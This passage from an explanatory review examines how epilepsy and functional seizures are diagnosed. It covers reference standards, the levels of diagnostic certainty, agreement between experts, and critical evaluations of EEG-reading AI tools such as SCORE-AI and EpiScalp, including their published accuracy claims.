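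Software for emergency EEGs already involves this kind of choice. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Clarity, a program that raises an alarm when seizure activity fills more than a set share of the recording. In an analysis of 353 recordings with the share set at 10%, it detected 88% of cases of status epilepticus and gave no alarm in 60% of the recordings without it. Luo and colleagues suggest a low setting for screening and a much higher one, such as 90%, for deciding which patients an expert should see first. The share measures the amount of seizure activity, not the likelihood that the patient has epilepsy, but whoever sets it is still deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case.

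If the program reported a reliable probability, the neurologist could compare it with the treatment threshold for each patient. The word "functional" alone could mean a 2% chance of epilepsy or a 45% chance. The neurologist should treat the woman for epilepsy at 45% but not at 2%, whether or not the woman is pregnant.

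## What makes a diagnosis certain

If a program's probabilities are reliable, about 30 of every 100 people it gives a 30% chance of epilepsy should have it. To check this, researchers need to know what each patient had. No test can establish that for everyone, so they choose a reference standard, a method whose diagnosis they treat as correct when testing other methods. For seizures, this is usually video-EEG monitoring.

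The reference standard, video-EEG, still depends on a doctor's judgement of the recording, which can be wrong. Korabathina, Benbadis and LaFrance (2007), in *Reliability of EEG-video for the Diagnosis of Seizures versus Non-epileptic Events*, point out that no confirmatory test such as pathology exists. When a scan suggests a tumour, by contrast, a laboratory can check the diagnosis by examining a tissue sample. Mistakes in the standard also distort the measured accuracy of any test scored against it. If the standard is wrong about 5 of 100 patients, a program that diagnoses all 100 correctly will score 95%, while a program that makes the same five mistakes and no others will score 100%.

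### The four levels of certainty

Many patients never have an episode during monitoring, and many hospitals have no monitoring unit. An ILAE task force therefore set out four levels of diagnosis for functional seizures, graded by the supporting evidence, in *Minimum requirements for the diagnosis of psychogenic nonepileptic seizures* (LaFrance, Baker and colleagues, 2013). All four levels require a history that fits functional seizures.

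| Level | Who has seen an episode | EEG evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Only the patient or a witness, who describes it | No epileptiform activity between episodes |
| Probable | A clinician, in person or on video, who finds it typical of functional seizures | No epileptiform activity between episodes |
| Clinically established | A clinician experienced in seizure disorders, in person or on video | No epileptiform activity during a typical episode, recorded without video, of a kind that would show such activity if it were epileptic |
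| Documented | A clinician experienced in seizure disorders, on video-EEG | No epileptiform activity immediately before, during or after the episode |

The woman who collapsed in the supermarket could move through all four levels of certainty. Her diagnosis is possible if a bystander's account suggests a functional seizure and her routine EEG is normal. It becomes probable if her sister films the next collapse and a doctor finds it typical of a functional seizure. It could become clinically established if a portable EEG records a further collapse at home and an experienced clinician has watched an episode, even a different one. It becomes documented only with video-EEG.

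Even the lowest level requires an EEG, which researchers sometimes overlook. The report of six cases from Addis Ababa grades its diagnoses "possible" although none of the women had an EEG, so strictly they do not meet even that level. Other researchers merge levels, as in *Validation of ICD codes for the identification of patients with functional seizures*, which checked diagnosis codes against patients' charts and put the top two levels in one group and the bottom two in another.

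The levels rank the evidence for a diagnosis, but LaFrance and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured the levels' sensitivity or specificity. A "probable" diagnosis could therefore be right 80% of the time or 98%.

Researchers were still using the 2013 levels in 2026, but some want to change them. The ILAE task force that renamed the condition in 2025 stresses that it is not a diagnosis of exclusion (Hingray and colleagues), so failing to find epilepsy is not enough. The doctor should also see positive signs, which are features that point towards a functional seizure, such as resisted eye opening. *Ictal Observation of Positive Signs of Functional (Nonepileptic) Seizures* (Duarte, Pirnia and colleagues, 2025) followed the records of 549 adults in Pittsburgh with an initial diagnosis of functional seizures for a median of 1.8 years. Doctors later doubted the diagnosis in 89 patients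 (16%), all of whom had had an observed episode with no change on the scalp EEG and no positive signs. They did not doubt it in any patient whose episode had shown positive signs.

Of the 89 people, 42 eventually received a definite diagnosis of another condition. Epilepsy was the most common (20 people), followed by disorders of the nerves that control blood pressure and heart rate (5), migraine (4) and heart disease (3). Duarte and colleagues propose rewriting the levels of certainty to require positive signs. The 2013 wording already requires an episode "typical" of functional seizures, so the change would mainly stop doctors from treating a normal EEG as enough for a diagnosis. The perfect record of the positive signs probably overstates their accuracy, because doctors who have seen a convincing sign have little reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

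### How video-EEG decides a case, and how far experts agree

A recording is most persuasive when the EEG and the patient's behaviour could not occur together in an epileptic seizure. A relaxed, awake brain produces a regular rhythm called alpha. If this rhythm continues while a patient is truly unresponsive, the episode is very probably functional, since an epileptic seizure that takes away awareness should disrupt it. Staff therefore test awareness during the episode. The review *Psychogenic non-epileptic seizures (PNES) in the context of concurrent epilepsy* recommends asking the patient to put out their tongue and giving them a word to remember, then asking afterwards whether they recall it.

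During a convulsion, muscle activity often hides the brain's signals on the EEG, so the doctor reading it looks at the seconds before and after. An epileptic convulsion normally leaves the EEG altered for a while, so a normal trace straight afterwards favours a functional seizure. LaFrance and colleagues warn that doctors sometimes call an EEG normal when muscle activity has obscured the change. They also consider it essential to record the heart at the same time, because the heart rate tends to rise faster and further in epileptic seizures than in functional ones.

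LaFrance and colleagues describe agreement between experts as excellent when they have both the recording of a typical episode and the patient's history. Measured agreement has not always been that good. Researchers usually report it as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In a study whose raters saw only video, the overall kappa was 0.52. If two experts each called half of the recordings epileptic and half functional, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on 76%. In that study, kappa was 0.63 for functional seizures, 0.53 for epileptic ones and 0.21 for other events such as faints. An earlier study that included the EEG found similar agreement. Raters who don't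 know the patient's history have less information, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Agreement also cannot reveal mistakes that all the experts share. The guideline *Minimum standards for inpatient long-term video-EEG monitoring*, from the ILAE and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology, found only limited high-level evidence on specific aspects of diagnosis by video-EEG.

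### A frontal lobe seizure that the scalp EEG misses

A seizure in a small area deep in the frontal lobe may not show up on a scalp EEG, because scalp electrodes mainly detect synchronized activity across a fairly large area of the brain's surface. A man who wakes several times a week, thrashes his legs for half a minute and remembers it all could be having such seizures even if his EEG shows only muscle activity. The review of mixed diagnosis reports that only 10% to 30% of focal seizures in which the person stays aware show a definite change on scalp EEG.

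A normal EEG during such an episode is therefore weak evidence against epilepsy. If 20% of epileptic seizures like this man's showed a change on EEG, functional ones never did, and his doctor put the chance of epilepsy at 50% beforehand, a normal EEG would lower that chance only to 44%. Perhaps 98% of full epileptic convulsions would show a change if the trace were readable, so the same result during a full convulsion would lower the chance from 50% to 2%.

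The 2013 report excludes episodes from the upper levels of diagnostic certainty if they look like a thrashing frontal lobe seizure, or like a seizure limited to a sensation or a small movement, because doctors should not rely on a normal EEG in these cases. They have to rely on behaviour instead. Short episodes, stiff posturing and attacks that come only during sleep suggest a frontal lobe seizure. The EEG can still help by showing whether the patient was asleep when the attack began. About half of people with functional seizures say that some of their episodes arise from sleep, but recordings typically show that they were awake.

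Neurologists know that thrashing epileptic seizures are hard to diagnose. When they judged seizure videos in *How Neurologists Combine Clinical Signs and Subjective Factors*, their average certainty was 71% for these seizures and 97% for tonic–clonic ones.

### An admission with no episode

*A Retrospective Study Reviewing Timing to Onset of Habitual Psychogenic Non-Epileptic Seizures* (Cooper, Chester and colleagues, 2024) covers 50 people with suspected functional seizures who took video-EEG equipment home from a London hospital. Six had no usable video. Of the other 44, seven (16%) had no typical episode, although the recordings averaged 46 hours.

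Longer recording helps, but it can still be inconclusive. Ozkan, Turksever and colleagues (2023), in *Latency of epileptic and psychogenic nonepileptic seizures*, compared 48 patients with functional seizures and 51 with epileptic ones in a Turkish hospital. The first episode came after more than 48 hours in 12.5% of the functional group and 37.3% of the epileptic group. They also cite a study in which prolonged monitoring was inconclusive in 28% of the functional seizure group and 12.5% of the epilepsy group. Those groups presumably reflect the diagnosis doctors suspected, since an inconclusive admission does not establish one.

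A doctor learns little from an admission without an episode if the patient's episodes are rare. If they occur at random at an average rate of *r* per day, the chance of having none in *t* days is e^(−*rt*). Someone who has one a month has an 85% chance of having none in a five-day stay, and someone who has two a week still has a 24% chance. These figures are rough, because reducing medication improves the odds of recording an epileptic seizure and seizures often come in clusters. LaFrance and colleagues say that nobody knows how well five days without epileptiform activity predict that a patient does not have epilepsy. The diagnosis should keep the level of certainty it had before the admission.

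Studies of monitoring often leave out patients who have no episode while being recorded. Cooper and colleagues excluded seven such patients before calculating that the first episode came after about seven hours. They then suggested that 24 hours is highly likely to be enough when doctors strongly suspect functional seizures alone. That may be true for people who will have an episode during a short recording, but the study doesn't show whether it is true for the seven who had none. Ozkan and colleagues likewise included only patients whom monitoring had definitively diagnosed.

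### An episode that is not the usual one

Suppose the woman from the supermarket is admitted and, on the second day, feels dizzy and stares for a minute while her EEG stays normal. Her family has never seen her do this. The recording may show that this episode was functional, but it is not evidence about her collapses. LaFrance and colleagues say it is crucial for an eyewitness to confirm that the recorded episode is typical, and they want every type of episode the patient has to be recorded whenever possible. If no relative was in the room, staff can show one the video later.

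A recorded episode is more likely to mislead doctors when staff have provoked it. Doctors can record typical functional seizures in about two thirds of patients during a short outpatient visit by using flashing lights, deep breathing and the suggestion that these may bring on an attack. Many people then avoid a hospital admission. But a provoked episode may differ from the patient's usual ones, and if the patient also has epilepsy, it gives little idea of how often each kind of seizure occurs.

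### A patient with both conditions

When a patient has both epilepsy and functional seizures, even a perfect recording of a typical episode can lead to the wrong conclusion. A doctor who records a functional seizure may diagnose only functional seizures and withdraw the medication that was controlling the epilepsy. The review of mixed diagnosis advises staff to keep recording after the first episode if the patient has more than one type of episode, because the functional one may come first. In the Turkish data, the first functional seizure came after an average of 20 hours and the first epileptic one after 46, so a unit that stops at the first episode will tend to miss the epilepsy. In about a third of patients with both conditions, the functional seizures mimic the epileptic ones, so behaviour does not always distinguish them.

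The same review cites a meta-analysis by Kutlubaev and colleagues in which, on average, 22% of people with functional seizures also had epilepsy and 12% of people with epilepsy also had functional seizures. Estimates of the first figure commonly range from 10% to 30%. LaFrance and colleagues estimate it at about 10%, and up to 30% among people with an intellectual disability. In the Turkish unit, 18 of 66 patients with functional seizures (27%) also had epilepsy, and the researchers excluded them from their comparison.

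The two averages cannot both describe the general population. People with a mixed diagnosis belong to both groups, so if they make up 22% of people with functional seizures and 12% of people with epilepsy, epilepsy must be only 1.8 times as common as functional seizures. The Norwegian count implies that it is twenty to forty times as common. At that ratio, even the 22% figure would mean that only about 0.5% to 1% of people with epilepsy have functional seizures. The true share could be higher if many functional seizures go undiagnosed, but the 12% mostly describes patients at specialist centres.

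The estimates also depend on how much evidence researchers require. In the 2026 ILAE podcast episode *Epilepsy and functional/dissociative seizures*, Wesley Kerr and Shruti Iyer explain a scale, modelled on the 2013 levels, for grading the evidence for epilepsy in people who definitely have functional seizures. It appears to be the scale used in the chart review that Practical Neurology summarised. The shares below are approximate and come from their clinic in Pittsburgh.

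| Level of evidence for epilepsy | What it requires | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | No evidence of epilepsy | 63% |
| Possible | Only reported risk factors, such as attacks during sleep or a dislocated shoulder | 10% |
| Probable | Objective signs, such as epileptiform discharges between episodes or an MRI abnormality | 16% |
| Clinically established or documented | An observed epileptic seizure, or one recorded on EEG | 10% |

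About 10% of these patients have a mixed diagnosis if only the bottom row counts, and about a quarter do if the "probable" cases count too. Kerr often treats patients in the probable group as having epilepsy while he looks for better evidence. A study that labels each of them either "epilepsy" or "no epilepsy" hides that uncertainty from anyone who later uses its data.

### Follow-up, drug withdrawal and expert panels

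Researchers who cannot record an episode can follow the patient over years instead. The patient may eventually have an unmistakable seizure or develop signs of another disease. Follow-up corrected many diagnoses in Pittsburgh and Lebanon, but it often ends without an answer. Of the 89 patients in Pittsburgh whose functional diagnosis came into doubt, 47 still had no certain alternative. Patients also stop attending, and doctors may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. A later seizure can also mislead, because some people develop a second condition. For example, new functional seizures follow 1.8% to 8.8% of epilepsy operations, and they don't show that the original epilepsy diagnosis was wrong.

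Improvement after the diagnosis does not prove it correct either. In up to 30% of patients with functional seizures, the seizures stop immediately after a doctor explains the diagnosis. LaFrance and colleagues accept this as supporting evidence but point out that some epilepsies also have periods with few or no seizures.

They say the only hard evidence against epilepsy is that the patient has no epileptic seizures after stopping anti-seizure medication. The risk of unmasking epilepsy is very low in people with functional seizures who meet a few simple criteria, and doctors can withdraw the drugs in hospital when they are more worried about this. But the patient has to stay off the drugs long enough for a seizure to be likely if they do have epilepsy. If seizures came at random, a person with untreated epilepsy who averaged one a month would have a 5% chance of having none for three months.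 Someone who averaged one every two years would have the same chance of having none for six years.

Withdrawing antiseizure drugs works best as a test of the diagnosis in people whose episodes then stop altogether. If episodes continue, someone still has to decide whether they are epileptic. Doctors are also reluctant to withdraw drugs from anyone they think might have epilepsy, so the test is used on a selected group.

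A third approach is to ask several experts to review the evidence and agree on a diagnosis. It's quick, and it works for patients who have never had a recorded episode, but the panel can't recover information that nobody collected. High agreement may also mean only that the cases were easy. In *The Validity and Reliability of Characterizing Epilepsy Based on an External Review*, two reviewers who read the records of 80 people reached a kappa of 0.907 and correctly identified nearly everyone with epilepsy. But 37 of the 80 were taking anti-seizure drugs for other reasons, 29 of them for nerve pain, and epilepsy is much easier to distinguish from nerve pain than from functional seizures.

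Expert panels can make a set of cases easier to diagnose by excluding the hard ones. *Semiological differences of functional seizures between pediatrics and adults* included patients only if at least two epilepsy specialists in Cairo agreed on the diagnosis, and excluded people whose recordings were too unclear to analyse. These criteria are reasonable for a study of what functional seizures look like, but they would make a test of a diagnostic tool too easy.

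### The patients missing from the test

The Functional/Dissociative Seizures Likelihood Score is a machine-learning tool that uses a patient's history to estimate how likely they are to have functional seizures. *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis* (2026) tested whether the score improved clinicians' diagnoses by giving them 117 written cases, followed by the score. The cases included mixed diagnoses and other seizure-like events, which made the test harder than a choice between epileptic and functional seizures. But every patient had had episodes recorded on video-EEG, whereas clinicians would most need the score when they have no recorded episode.

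The researchers needed those recordings to know which answers were right. But requiring them excluded people like the seven in London who had no episode, and anyone whose recording was unreadable or whose hospital had no monitoring unit. These are the patients whose doctors most want help. Their episodes may be rarer or harder to classify, so the tool could do worse on them, and a test limited to patients with a certain diagnosis cannot show by how much.

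## EEG readings by doctors and by machines

Many people with suspected seizures never have an episode during an EEG recording, so their doctors have to work from a routine EEG. Whether that EEG is abnormal and whether the patient has epilepsy are questions that are easy to confuse, and their answers often differ. The EEG may be normal on the day of the test in someone with epilepsy, or show genuine epileptiform discharges in someone without it.

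Faiman, Sparks and colleagues (2023), in *Limited clinical validity of univariate resting-state EEG markers for classifying seizure disorders*, studied 148 adults at King's College Hospital in London. At the time of the EEG, none was taking a drug that acts on the brain. Specialists later diagnosed epilepsy in 75 and functional seizures in 73.

| EEG result | Epilepsy (75) | Functional seizures (73) |
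|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22 (29%) | 57 (78%) |
| Abnormal, but not specific to epilepsy | 25 (33%) | 14 (19%) |
| Epileptiform discharges | 28 (37%) | 2 (3%) |

Even a perfect reader would have found discharges in only 37% of the people with epilepsy. The comparison between the groups is also partly circular, because specialists used discharges to confirm many of the epilepsy diagnoses.

### Normal waves that doctors read as epileptic

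A routine EEG usually lasts 20 minutes and uses 19 electrodes, according to the review *Epilepsy Diagnosis When the Routine Ancillary Tests Are Normal*. Staff ask the patient to breathe deeply, and then they flash a light, because either can bring out abnormalities. The discharges doctors look for last only a fraction of a second.

*Seminar in Epileptology* (Alcala-Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), a teaching paper based on the ILAE's curriculum, lists six criteria for a discharge. The wave should be sharp or spiky, asymmetrical, and different in duration from the waves around it. It should also be followed by a slow wave, disrupt the background rhythm, and have a pattern across the electrodes that suggests a source in the brain.

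Several normal waves meet some of these criteria. Vertex waves are sharp waves that appear over the top of the head in light sleep, and in children they can be spiky and come in runs. Young children often produce bursts of large slow waves as they fall asleep, and faster activity on top of these waves can make them look notched. Wicket spikes are arch-shaped waves over the temples, mostly in drowsy adults. Many of these lookalikes appear in drowsiness and light sleep, which makes recordings harder to interpret because those that include sleep are also more likely to contain true discharges.

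Selim Benbadis of the University of South Florida has written about such misreadings since at least 2008. Gélisse, Benbadis and colleagues were still warning about them in *Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants* (2024). Alcala-Zermeno and colleagues consider over-reading, in which a doctor calls a normal recording abnormal, more common and more harmful than overlooking a real abnormality. Over-reading can lead to unnecessary treatment that takes years to undo.

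One set of 60 difficult routine EEGs, all containing sharp waves of some kind, gives an idea of how often experts over-read. Half of the patients had epilepsy and half had non-epileptic events, which doctors had established by recording their usual episodes on video-EEG. The results in Meglio (2023), *AI Model SCORE-AI Shows Clinical Utility in Reading Abnormal EEGs*, imply that at least two of three experts called the recording "epileptiform" for 8 of the 30 people without epilepsy. The rate would be lower in ordinary practice, where many recordings contain no sharp waves to misjudge. Some of the eight may also have had real epileptiform discharges, which would not count as over-reading.

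Real epileptiform discharges occur in some people who have never had a seizure. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* cites studies that found epileptiform abnormalities in 0.5% of healthy adults and generalized discharges in 0.9% of healthy schoolchildren. The rates are much higher in affected families. Discharges were found in 37% of the children of people with epilepsy, and in 6% of the healthy parents, siblings and children of people with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy, a generalized epilepsy that usually begins in the teens. If a patient's mother has epilepsy, discharges on the patient's EEG may only show that the patient has inherited a tendency to produce them, but a doctor may count the family history and the EEG as two separate pieces of evidence for epilepsy.

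When a person without epilepsy has epileptiform abnormalities on an EEG, a correct reading leads to a false-positive diagnosis only if the doctor relies on it too heavily. In *Clinical characteristics and diagnoses of 1213 children*, 42 of the 737 children without epilepsy (5.7%) had such abnormalities on the clinic's EEG. The doctors rejected epilepsy at the first consultation for 10 of the 42, attributing the finding to causes such as sensitivity to flashing light or a genetic mutation. About half of the 42 initially had an unclear diagnosis. The doctors wrongly diagnosed epilepsy in six of the 737 children, so at most six of the 42 epileptiform EEGs (14%) can have led directly to a false-positive diagnosis. Doctors who see fewer children with seizures might rely on the EEG more.

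### How far experts agree on a routine EEG

For another test set, 11 experts each read the same 100 routine EEGs. Meglio reports their agreement as Gwet's AC1, which, like the kappa used for recorded episodes, corrects for chance. It was 0.9 for generalized discharges and 0.63 to 0.72 for focal discharges, diffuse non-epileptiform abnormalities and normal recordings. (The article also lists focal epileptiform findings at 0.50 to 0.59, which is presumably a slip for focal findings that are not epileptiform.)

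The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks if few of the recordings had generalized discharges. AC1 and kappa use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no finding that readers report in an average share π of recordings, AC1 takes chance agreement to be

2π(1 − π)

Suppose two experts each report generalized discharges in 10 of 100 recordings but agree on only five of them. They also agree that 85 recordings have none, so their observed agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is calculated as 18% for AC1 and 82% for kappa, so AC1 is 0.88 and kappa is 0.44. Both values are correct, but a patient whose recording shows a possible discharge would care more that the experts agreed on only half of the recordings each called positive.

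Holberg EEG, a Norwegian company that makes software for reading EEGs, describes agreement among experts as "only moderate" in a trial protocol that cites studies from 1992 and 2006. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but agreement on focal findings is not much better in newer results.

### SCORE-AI and what it was trained to do

The Norwegian company's software is based on SCORE-AI, which Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues describe in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They trained it on 30,493 routine EEGs recorded between 2014 and 2020 and annotated by 17 experts. The patients were over three months old and not critically ill. SCORE-AI is a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from examples which patterns in the traces go with which annotations.

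The model takes in the EEG and the patient's age and sex. It classifies the recording as normal or abnormal and sorts abnormalities into four categories: focal epileptiform, generalized epileptiform, focal non-epileptiform and diffuse non-epileptiform. None of these categories is a diagnosis. "Focal epileptiform" would be the correct output for a child who has focal discharges but does not have epilepsy because they have never had a seizure.

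The model was trained to reproduce the experts' annotations, so it can also learn any mistakes the experts share. Two of its three test sets, the 100 EEGs with 11 readers and a set of 9,785 EEGs from one centre with 14 readers, could not reveal such mistakes because they also used expert readings as the standard. The AUC for the different categories was between 0.89 and 0.96. In the larger set, the model agreed with the clinical readings about as well as experts agree with each other on normal recordings and generalized discharges, and better than that on the other categories. It did slightly worse on recordings shorter than 20 minutes.

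The best-known comparison with doctors used the third test set, the 60 difficult EEGs from patients whose diagnoses did not depend on anyone's reading of the routine recording.

| | SCORE-AI | Majority of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy, read as epileptiform | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |
| No epilepsy, read as not epileptiform | 27 of 30 (90%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Correct overall | 53 of 60 (88.3%) | 50 of 60 (83.3%) |

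The difference in specificity, 90% against 73.3%, amounts to five recordings. With only 30 patients, the model's true specificity could plausibly be between 74% and 97%, and the experts' between 56% and 86%. Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath (2026), in *Rewiring the brain*, call the difference significant and say it comes from a "representative multicentre test set". The figures come from the 60 selected recordings, and an exact test that pairs the two readings of each recording gives a p-value of at least 0.06. The model also missed two more people with epilepsy than the experts did, so it may simply have used a stricter threshold for calling a wave epileptiform, as a more cautious expert would.

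SCORE-AI clearly did better than three older programs on these recordings. Encevis and Persyst flagged nearly everyone with epilepsy, and SpikeNet flagged two thirds, but the three programs also wrongly flagged between 11 and 29 of the 30 people without epilepsy (specificities of 63% to 3%). Tveit and colleagues report that earlier models made 0.73 false detections a minute, or about 15 in a 20-minute EEG.

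The sensitivity of 86.7% applies only to people with epilepsy whose routine EEG contains sharp waves. In the London study, 37% of people with epilepsy had discharges. If SCORE-AI detected 87% of those, it would flag about 32% of everyone with epilepsy and report no epileptiform abnormality in the rest, mostly correctly, because most of their recordings contain no discharges. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* describes SCORE-AI and SpikeNet as particularly suited to identifying recordings without discharges. That could save experts time, as long as nobody takes the result to rule out epilepsy.

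### Later tests and regulatory clearance

When the results came out, two outside neurologists raised objections in MDedge's *AI matches expert interpretation of routine EEGs*. Daniel Friedman of NYU Langone pointed out that the recordings came from specialist centres with high technical standards. The other said that researchers had tested SCORE-AI only by itself, whereas doctors would use it alongside their own reading.

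Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy*, describe a later test that partly addresses Friedman's criticism. Researchers tested the unchanged model on 104 patients from a different region, whose hospital used different EEG equipment, and took the true diagnosis from health records and long-term follow-up. The model performed as well as experienced experts. This is better evidence than the set of 60, because the patients were new to the developers and follow-up does not depend on one reader's opinion. However, the sample is still small, Kahlon and colleagues note that most of the patients were over 15, and several of the review's authors helped to develop SCORE-AI. The test also doesn't show whether doctors make better diagnoses when they have the software's reading.

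The FDA did not require evidence of that kind when it cleared the commercial version, autoSCORE, in January 2024 (FDA, 2024) and version 2.0 in April 2025 (FDA, 2025). Each time, it found the software "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. Ryvlin and colleagues report approvals in the European Union and Australia as well. Under the American indications for use, which Innolitics reproduces, the user must review the EEG and reach an independent conclusion, and autoSCORE is "not intended to provide information for diagnosis". Natus, which now owns autoSCORE, advertises "Expert-Level EEG Interpretation" on its product page, *autoSCORE™ AI-powered EEG Analysis*. The claim is compatible with the FDA's wording if "interpretation" means reading the trace, but a busy doctor could easily take it to include diagnosis.

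### EpiScalp and the search for epilepsy in a normal EEG

A program such as SCORE-AI cannot add anything when the EEG looks normal. Other researchers are looking for signs of epilepsy in these EEGs that human readers cannot see. The most publicised of their tools is EpiScalp, which was developed by a group including Sridevi Sarma and Khalil Husari at Johns Hopkins University.

EpiScalp treats the brain as a network. For each short stretch of EEG, it fits a model of how the signals at all the electrodes at one moment predict the signals at the next:

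**x**(*t* + 1) = **A** **x**(*t*)

Here **x**(*t*) is the list of voltages at the *N* electrodes at time *t*, and **A** is an *N* × *N* table of numbers. Each number measures how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the next voltage at another. The model is linear because each prediction is a weighted sum, and time-invariant because the weights stay the same within the stretch.

The program derives two measures from this table. The source-sink index shows whether an electrode mainly influences others (a source) or mainly responds to them (a sink). Neural fragility is higher when a smaller change in an electrode's connections would make the network unstable, so that activity grows instead of dying away. In a network with one electrode, a weight of 0.95 makes the signal shrink by 5% at each step, and raising the weight by just over 0.05 would make it grow. A weight of 0.70 would have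 to rise by more than 0.30, so that network is less fragile.

Researchers had already used both measures to locate the source of seizures in recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Hays, Kamali and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *EpiScalp™* that, in a person with epilepsy, the area where seizures start should be highly fragile and act as a strong sink, with neighbouring areas restraining or driving its activity. They expected this pattern to be visible in scalp recordings even between seizures. EpiScalp uses logistic regression to convert a weighted sum of the measures into a probability of epilepsy.

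Myers, Gunnarsdottir and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Epilepsy with Normal Interictal EEG Using Dynamic Network Models*, tested the idea on 218 patients from several centres. All had suspected epilepsy and a normal first EEG, and a later stay in a monitoring unit established the diagnosis. About 46% had epilepsy. The researchers held out 10% of the patients and trained the model on the rest using ten-fold cross-validation, in which a model learns from nine tenths of the group and classifies the remaining tenth, repeating until every patient in the group has been classified. They report a sensitivity of 83.5%, a specificity of 96.3% and an accuracy of 90.4%.

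Those three percentages almost certainly come from the cross-validation, not the held-out patients. Press reports mention 198 patients, 91 of them with epilepsy, and only these counts produce all three percentages exactly.

| | Epilepsy (91) | No epilepsy (107) |
|---|---|---|
| EpiScalp indicates epilepsy | 76 | 4 |
| EpiScalp indicates no epilepsy | 15 | 103 |

That leaves about 20 held-out patients, too few to measure accuracy well. Cross-validation is a legitimate test, but it tends to overestimate accuracy somewhat if the developers tried several versions of a model and kept the one that did best on the same patients. Testing on patients the developers have not used at all gives a less biased estimate.

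### Where the "70% fewer misdiagnoses" comes from

Epilepsy Action Australia's *New epilepsy tech could cut misdiagnoses by nearly 70% using routine EEGs* and The Engineer's *EpiScalp could reduce misdiagnosis of epilepsy* both report that EpiScalp ruled out 96% of false positives and cut potential misdiagnoses from 54% to 17%, a relative reduction of 69%.

The 54% is the share of patients who did not have epilepsy (107 of 198). It would be a misdiagnosis rate only if doctors had diagnosed epilepsy in all of them. All these patients had normal EEGs and went on to monitoring, so some of their doctors must have had doubts. Neither report gives the number of patients who had been wrongly diagnosed with epilepsy.

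The 17% is harder to explain. EpiScalp would have misclassified 4 of the 107 people without epilepsy, which is 4% of that group and 2% of all 198 patients. Including the 15 people whose epilepsy it missed, it was wrong about 19 patients, or 10%. The closest match to 17% is the share of people with epilepsy whom it missed, 15 of 91, or 16.5%. If that is the source, the headline uses the share of patients without epilepsy as its figure before the test and the share of epilepsy cases missed as its figure after it. A summary by CURE Epilepsy, *New Epilepsy Tech Could Cut Misdiagnoses by Nearly 70% Using Routine EEGs*, gives 119 patients with epilepsy and 99 without, but it seems to have swapped the two groups, since fewer than half of the patients had epilepsy.

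To measure a real reduction, researchers would have to record what doctors diagnosed before and after seeing EpiScalp's result.

### When the tool gives no answer

In December 2025, EpiScalp's developers presented two further tests in which the tool gave no answer for patients it could not classify with confidence. The first used routine EEGs from 59 patients who had had a first seizure-like event, 36 with normal recordings and 23 with abnormal ones. Hays and colleagues report that EpiScalp gave a prediction for 39 patients and was right for 95% of them. The second test used the first hour of recording from 23 patients in monitoring units. EpiScalp gave a prediction for 17, with a reported accuracy of 83%.

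Including the unanswered cases gives a different picture.

| | Routine EEG (59 patients) | Monitoring unit (23 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 37 (63%) | 14 (61%) |
| Wrong answer | 2 (3%) | 3 (13%) |
| No answer | 20 (34%) | 6 (26%) |

So about six in ten patients got a correct answer in each test. That share counts abstentions as errors, so it isn't a fair measure of the tool's accuracy. Tossing a coin for the remaining cases would have brought the expected number of correct answers to 47 of 59 (80%) and 17 of 23 (74%). The results from the monitoring units are also very uncertain. They are consistent with correct answers for 5 of 6 people with epilepsy and 9 of 11 without it, but with only 17 patients, the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 94%.

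EpiScalp was less likely to give an answer for patients with normal EEGs, who most needed one. Its reported accuracy for abnormal EEGs was 94%, which fits one error in 16 to 18 answers. It must therefore have given 21 to 23 answers for the 36 patients with normal EEGs, leaving 36% to 42% of them without an answer, compared with 22% to 30% of the patients with abnormal EEGs.

Abstaining from unclear cases is sensible. The specialists in Lebanon who could leave a case undiagnosed made far fewer mistakes than they would have by guessing. But a developer can raise the accuracy of almost any tool by letting it answer fewer cases. Suppose a program scores each patient from 0 to 100, reports "no epilepsy" below 30 and "epilepsy" above 70, and abstains in between. If its developer moves the limits to 10 and 90, only the clearest cases get an answer, and the accuracy among them will usually rise.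 The accuracy therefore means little without the share of patients who got an answer, and the developer should fix the limits before seeing the test results. The limits should also suit the doctor's treatment threshold, just as a single cut-off should.

According to *A Scalp-EEG Tool for Epilepsy Diagnosis*, an announcement from the engineering society IEEE, the biomarker behind EpiScalp is being tested at three large American epilepsy centres. An independent test would be especially useful because Hays and several co-authors work for NeuroLogic Solutions, and the abstracts describe the algorithm as patent-protected.

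### Predicting a second seizure

Zanardini, Moesman and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of IED-free EEG Responses for Assisted Epilepsy Diagnosis*, tested software on a different task, identifying epilepsy from EEGs that contained no discharges. The EEGs came from 141 adults who had gone to an emergency department in Rotterdam after a first confirmed tonic–clonic seizure. The researchers excluded patients with an obvious cause, such as a stroke. They followed the 141 patients for at least a year and counted the 40 who had another seizure as having epilepsy and the other 101 as not having it.

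Some of the 101 people may have had a second seizure after the follow-up ended. Everyone in the study had had an epileptic seizure, so the study did not test whether the software can distinguish epilepsy from fainting or functional seizures.

The software did best on the part of the EEG recorded during flashing lights, with an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.756 on the resting EEG. At a setting that identified 80% of the people who had another seizure (32 of 40), its specificity was about 68%, so it would also flag about 33 of the 101 people who did not. A flagged patient's chance of another seizure would be about 50%, compared with 28% for the whole group. This is below the 60% that the ILAE requires for a diagnosis after one seizure, but the ILAE's figure covers ten years, and the flagged patients' risk might reach 60% over that period.

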